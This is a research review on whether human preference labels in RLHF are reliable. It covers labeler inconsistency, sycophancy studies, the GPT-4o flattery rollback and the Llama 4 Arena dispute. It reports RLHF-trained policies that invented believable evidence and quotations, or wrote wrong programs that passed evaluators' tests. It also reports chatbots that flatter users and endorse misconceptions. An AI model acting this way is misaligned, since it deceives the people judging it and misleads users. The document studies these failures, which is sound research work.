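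Participants made the same choice again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). A higher rate for stronger preferences is expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The overall rate is also uncertain by at least 11 points either way. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, which should have made consistent choices easier.

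They responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" choices. It predicted 72.8% of them, about the same rate at which participants repeated such choices. Leaving out the weaker preferences made the test labels more reliable, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on close calls.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of moral choices, in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers reshuffled the features and the patients' positions each time to make the repeats hard to recognise. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions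 and passed every attention check.

On average, participants departed from their more common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will make the same choice on two showings of the same comparison 68% of the time, so the hardest comparisons were about as unstable as the chatbot answers. People in general may be less consistent than these participants, because two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more diligent.

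Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the predictions agreed. Random error would reduce agreement by the same amount whatever the gap, so some people had probably changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features, while others varied with no clear direction. A developer should average out random variation, but if people have reconsidered, using their later choices would make more sense.

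Measured consistency also depends on what counts as the same answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. Their two ratings of overall similarity matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases (67%) and were within one point of each other in all 24. These labelers were judging similarity, which is a different task from choosing the better answer.

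Saravanan and colleagues' formula needs data from several people who each judge the same items more than once. Neither the three-day test nor PluriHarms provides this. In the three-day test, people judged answers to their own questions, so each pair had only one labeler. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the same prompts, but each person rated them only once.

### Similar prompts in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In PRISM, people talked with language models and rated their answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was from 0 to 100. To create the prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected mostly borderline ones.

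To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is at most 1. They called a labeler inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if their two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in a labeler's scores.

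| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Chatbot answers | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Minimum similarity of prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median share of inconsistent pairs per labeler | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These percentages don't measure how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people had scored two different answers, and a person with perfectly stable preferences would often score them differently.

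The same problem probably explains a puzzling result in the paper's appendix. In a robustness check with the same minimum similarity of 0.9, the researchers counted 43,933 pairs in PRISM instead of 683, and 54.9% were inconsistent. This rate hardly changed when they lowered the minimum to 0.6 or raised it to 1. If people were reacting to small differences in wording, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became identical. But PRISM's participants compared several answers to each prompt, so most of these pairs are probably a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

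### The 44 exact repeats

The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same answer by the same model to the same prompt. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups.

| Classification | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
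| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge the answer | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the labeler seems to have misread or misunderstood | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | An answer that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
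| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers grouped the cases by considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted and whether a stable preference was plausible. They classed all 18 cases with greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight with factual questions and none of the other 18. Because they had used the type of content to assign the groups, a strong association between the two was almost guaranteed, but the paper presents it as evidence that the groups are meaningful.

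The scores alone aren't enough to separate the groups. A labeler who scores a correct factual answer 89 and then 15 may have no preference, or may have misread the answer or moved the slider by mistake. An answer's score could also depend on the other answers shown with it. The same greeting might reasonably get 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a study of inconsistent cases can't show how common they are. The 44 cases show that large swings in score happen, but estimating how often would also require the number of exact repeats on which people gave similar scores.

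### Reactions to wording

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, and only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to use. The 673 observations are the ratings that up to 100 people gave to these pairs. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was more harmful. The study counted a person's ratings as strongly inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points on an equivalent pair, or if they rated the less harmful prompt in one of the other pairs as more harmful by over 15 points.

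| Subject | Difference between the prompts | Average ratings | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | None that matters | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | None that matters | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | None that matters | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First concerns younger children | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3% |
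| School records | Second asks for more personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Second is more graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10% |
| Self-injury | First mentions avoiding the risks | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11% |

One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Overall, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. This is a better estimate of the problem than the 35.7% above, which counts every large difference, including those a careful labeler should produce. By the study's own classification, the person had correctly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs counted in that figure.

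Even the 11.6% depends on what the researcher expected. The self-injury prompt that mentions avoiding the risks should be less harmful if the stated motive is sincere, but a labeler might suspect a pretext. The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent either, since one asks how to raise the reactivity "ignoring alarms" and the other asks for maximum power output, which sounds more like engineering. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two reworded pairs, and found a statistically significant effect of wording for one pair.

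### Leaving out the inconsistent labelers

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent labelers flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This claim uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve similar pairs. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each labeler and theme, the researchers then calculated

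inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that labeler's ratings

They interpret a low ratio as a sign of structured preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But the prompts within a theme were meant to differ in harmfulness. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from innocent to dangerous. A labeler who reads them carefully and rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a high ratio, while one who rates all five about 80 because the subject is worrying gets a low one. In the study's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between labelers for only about a tenth. The ratio therefore seems to depend more on which prompts a theme contains than on who rated them.

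Labelers with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But labelers who object to whole subjects would have both low ratios and high ratings, so the correlation may reflect differences in strictness. Li and colleagues found small but systematic differences in strictness in the same data. For example, people who had seen more abuse online rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful.

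The paper also seems to overstate the size of the effect. It describes filtering as shifting ratings by 13.2 points, but that is how much higher the more consistent half of the labelers rated than the other half. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five labelers for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the labelers could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. The paper doesn't compare these results with those from a random half of the labelers, which would also change some verdicts, especially in a dataset of borderline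 prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one. If filtering removes mostly permissive labelers, it may just replace one set of values with another.

### Lapses, random errors and noise models

Inattention is the simplest explanation for inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. The first objection is weak, because someone can pass a check and still lose concentration over 150 prompts. The table of pairs gives some support to the second. Only 5% of people gave very different ratings to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs, and lapses alone should affect all three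 pairs about equally. However, technical requests are harder to read, and people who don't understand one may guess.

Majority votes remove much of the random error in labels, and in the theory of Aouad and colleagues such error only makes learning less efficient. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some errors point in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. In their data, more than a fifth of people moved by over 30 points for the app, but the movements cancelled and the averages differed by only 1.1. For the reactor, the averages differed by 14.9, and recruiting more labelers would not remove that difference.

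A more technical objection is that existing methods can already handle unreliable labels. A reward model can estimate how reliable each labeler is or how difficult each comparison is, and give doubtful labels less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but argue that the four kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the interface where people misunderstand it, and keep genuine preferences. This advice is sensible if developers can tell the four kinds apart, but doing so took a researcher's judgement for each of the 44 cases. Estimating reliability or difficulty doesn't require that judgement, but it does require repeated labels to distinguish labelers who contradict themselves from those who consistently hold unusual preferences.

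### Order, reading and beliefs

Labelers could also favour whichever answer they see first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of this when 300 people compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, shown in random positions. This rules out a large average bias in that setting, but some people may favour the left-hand answer and others the right-hand one. Detecting that would require showing the same person the same pair in both orders.

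The study's main purpose was to record how people read. The researchers blurred all the text except where the participant pointed the mouse, so they could track which words each person looked at. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. They often skipped the ends of answers, especially the ones they rejected, which suggests that many had decided partway through. They went back to reread something in 54% of cases, most often the answer they then chose.

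In a study by de Langis and colleagues, labelers who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed read more slowly and went back and forth between the two answers more often. Close comparisons may cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so making people read differently wouldn't necessarily improve their labels. The share of words that people read was unrelated to agreement, but labelers who all skip the last paragraph can miss the same mistake and still agree. The researchers note that reading through a mouse pointer is unnatural. Their participants also didn't repeat any comparisons, so we don't know whether someone who reads a different part of an answer the second time makes a different choice.

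Labelers' beliefs about a system can also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), people compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error. Before choosing, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing.

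People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the choices they made with extremely high confidence, so the result may not apply to ordinary labels.

A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake here, because the better clip depends on what the car will be able to do after training. Driving close to a cliff, for example, is a good route for a skilled driver but a bad one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent on a grid that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the agent moved randomly 50% of the time, it earned −7.4 points on average if the simulated labeler knew this rate, and −8.5 if the labeler assumed the agent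 had perfect control. Knowing the true rate gave the best result at three of the four rates they tried, but at 10%, assuming perfect control worked better.

They also prove that, in a simple setting with error-free labels, if a labeler misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the misjudgement.

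Something similar could happen with chatbots. A labeler who believes a model can look up sources might choose an answer full of precise citations, while one who knows it can't might choose the answer that admits uncertainty. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour from time to time during data collection.

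## Experiments in which people judge trained models

Even if a reward model copied its labelers exactly, a policy trained against it could learn whatever makes people choose bad answers. To test for this, researchers show people a trained policy's answers and compare their judgements with other information about the answers, such as whether they are correct.

### A fault that people caught

In an early experiment from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation produced summaries that labelers liked more, as the reward model predicted. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the predicted win rate kept rising but the real one fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively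 correlated with the labelers' choices.

The most heavily optimised summaries were misspelt and barely readable, so labelers easily rejected them. The reward model was at fault, and anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed. Stiennon and colleagues measured this curve with an earlier version of their reward model, so it doesn't describe their final system. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in simulation, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used judgements from real people.

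### Wrong answers that people accepted

People might not notice the fault if the policy learned to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks where they could check correctness independently.

In the first task, the policy answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The correct options came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages with no time limit. In the second task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which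 averaged 34 per problem.

The evaluators were better than typical crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a training round that removed those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the policy had written them before or after training.

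Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

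| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing after training.

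Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training), so they hadn't become careless. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reward model, 76% with the second and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few easily misled people. The programming result, however, rests on ten people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

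On the reading task, the trained policy invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained policy's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading.

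Wen and colleagues then trained policies on the true reward, which was given only for correct options and for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers accepted increased far less than before, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the earlier result. However, approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the policy had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A developer who relied on approval there would have preferred the earlier policy, which had learned to persuade, over the one trained for correctness.

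### Objections to the set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their training procedure as standard. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

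Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated the shortened text insufficient to settle the question in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check the answer, so better-sounding arguments were almost the only way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

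They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the new model and format but again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

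Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking had already disappeared in that last run, but they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. This definition excludes Wen and colleagues' central finding, that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. The rerun also covered only one of the three settings. A policy that is right 72% of the time is much more useful than one that guesses, but the rerun had no human evaluators, so it didn't test whether people would spot the 28% of answers that were wrong.

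In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they left the passage out deliberately to simulate flawed supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They add that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that they never rewarded the model for deceiving evaluators. A commenter on the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, objects that the original paper presented its set-up as natural and that later papers cite it that way.

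The evaluators' results give the reply some support. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes and were right only 57% to 59% of the time even before training, so having the passage helped them little. But a developer can easily give a reward model the text it needs, and a reward model without that text doesn't faithfully imitate labelers who have read it. The reading task is therefore good evidence that hurried people can be talked into wrong answers, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training produces a policy that does this.

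The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the task. The programming reward also came closest to matching human judgement. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and only 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. Training on this reward still raised the share of wrong programs that people accepted by 18 percentage points.

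### Agreement and assertive tone

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer make people prefer it, using the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model described how the two answers in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness or friendliness, and a statistical model predicted the labeler's choice from those differences. Whether an answer matched the user's stated views was among the best predictors.

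They also asked people to choose between two answers to someone who holds a common misconception, one that corrected it and one that persuasively endorsed it. People usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the endorsement to a correction with a full explanation 45% of the time.

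Wen and colleagues point out that the flattering answers in this test came from a model instructed to deceive. The test therefore measures what people would accept from a policy that had learned to write this way, not whether ordinary training would produce one. The analysis of existing labels doesn't have this problem, though agreement may be correlated with other qualities missing from the list of features.

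In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Judged against more careful expert checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. This could partly explain why Fein and colleagues found that reward models often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

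Asking labelers to mark errors separately is a common remedy for vague preferences, but the result on tone suggests that it only partly works, because a confident style affects the error marks too. Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive. If so, training would make errors harder for the next round of labelers to notice.

### Rating advice that takes one's side

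Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people rate AI advice on personal conflicts, where facts cannot settle questions such as whether to apologise to a friend. They began with 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged against the poster in every case. Eleven language models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases on average.

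In one experiment, 804 people read one of four such conflicts and imagined that it was their own. Some then read GPT-4o's reply, which approved of what they had done, while others read a version rewritten to say they were in the wrong. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that had been told to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table gives the average ratings given by people who got approval, relative to those given by people who didn't.

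| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The difference in quality is about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people. Participants again imagined a conflict, but were told the reply came from either a person or an AI. Approval again made people feel more in the right (by 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 21%), and the stated source did not significantly affect either.

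Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. Some of those who talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective, fair or free from bias, and as a group they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. In the third experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*) that the flattery feels good and people aren't really aware of the dangers.

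The experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the conflict was about. People may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it was unfair to them, particularly in the live chats, where no outsider had judged who was at fault. A balanced adviser might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, however, the forum's readers had blamed the poster, so the higher ratings went to the reply that most outsiders would reject.

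Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings would make chatbots more flattering, but they didn't train one, and each participant rated a single adviser instead of comparing two. It also matters whose ratings developers use, because a user has more reason to enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel than a labeler who only reads about it. Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from paid labelers, which standard RLHF uses, from feedback by users, which they say has already led deployed systems to mislead people. The best-known case of trouble with user feedback is GPT-4o's flattering update in 2025.

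### What a final check by people can catch

Before releasing a model, developers often ask people whether its answers are better than the previous version's. This would have been enough to reject Stiennon and colleagues' worst summaries, because people can spot garbled text at a glance. It would not have been enough in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the errors took more work to find. Someone has to read a passage to catch a wrong answer about it, and may have to run dozens of tests to catch a faulty program.

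Some simple arithmetic shows why approval alone can't distinguish a better policy from a more persuasive one. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

approval = a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and people accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. If training leaves correctness unchanged but makes wrong answers convincing enough that people accept 60% of them, approval rises to 65%. Approval would also rise to 65% if people judged as before and the share of correct answers went up from 50% to about 83%.

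Adding evaluators would make the 65% figure more precise but would not show which of these had happened. Collecting fresh labels on the trained policy's answers helps when people can see the fault, but here it would do harm because the new labels would reward the persuasive mistakes. A developer can separate the two cases by including questions with known answers and counting how many wrong answers people accept. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had known answers. For the reading task, these came from people working without a time limit, so people could identify the errors, but not in the three minutes the evaluators had.

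More time may not help as much with advice. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Someone who rereads the conversation carefully will still have only one side of the story. A quarrel between friends also has no known correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues used the verdict of Reddit readers, who had heard only the poster's account.

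## Reports from deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked it. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Cases like this come from real use by very large numbers of people, and nobody designed them to produce a particular failure. But most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and they publish only part of what they measured.

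### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (instructions that the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation on 2 May.

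According to that longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

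An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a balanced one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the balanced answer ahead by 0.2, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. If the starting model produces the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the flattering answer 12% of the time with one change and 88% of the time with all three.

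OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change "may have played a part", that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes the weights of the signals, a measurement of how much sycophancy increased, or any results from training the same update without the thumbs data. Those results would help most in identifying the cause.

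The accounts also don't describe how OpenAI turned clicks into a reward. OpenAI may have trained a network to predict them, and the network could have exaggerated a mild taste for agreement. Or the clicks may have reflected users' taste accurately, and OpenAI may have given them too much weight. A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Someone who approves of a flattering reply might have preferred a balanced one.

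OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked fine, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because the numbers were favourable, and now says this was the wrong decision.

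The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. In such a trial, the company gives a small share of users the new model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among its measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on the first measure whether or not its answers are better. The other two also depend on what users like, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to advice that took their side.

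People who recognise the flattery often object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of users' posts about ChatGPT, classed about 10% of discussions as positive towards sycophancy or related behaviour. One user, who claimed to work in mental health, defended the affirming style. Another blamed ChatGPT's flattery for a deep conviction that a project would succeed. The study can't establish how many users liked the flattery, because people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it.

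OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure from clicks alone, because people click before they know how the advice turned out.

### Votes as the target

The same month, a dispute arose over Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Meta announced it with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. The site calculates its scores with a Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had deliberately tuned for votes, not to the model that people could download. The unmodified release ranked 32nd, according to Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

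After users raised questions, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the votes and the answers. They said in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

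Voters seem to have liked the experimental version partly for its style. The Decoder reported that it fell from second to fifth place when the site adjusted its ranking for features such as length and formatting. The site, now called Arena, later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With this adjustment, the experimental version again lost rank, as did xAI's Grok-3, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The analysis is observational, so cheerful answers may also have been better in ways that the adjustment missed. Style also can't easily explain the whole gap between second and 32nd place, since adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by only three places.

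The word "customized" does not specify how Meta produced the model. Meta could have trained it against a reward model fitted to votes, picked it from many candidates, or both. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site leading up to the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is applying best-of-n selection to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. The published score will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good, because the top-scoring variant is likely to have been lucky with its votes.

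Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the gap between the identical copies is statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above their average.

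Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing many variants. LMArena rightly objects that the result depends on how much the researchers made the simulated variants differ. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

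New votes correct for luck, but not for a preference that voters share. If a company picks the most cheerful of 27 variants because voters reward cheerfulness, later voters will reward it too. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This follows if a better model is simply one that wins more votes, but not if accuracy or good advice also counts. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, had been popular in its trial.

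A developer can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They saw little benefit on other tests. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI judge, not human voters, scores the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can specialise in the site's prompts than that it would win more votes there.

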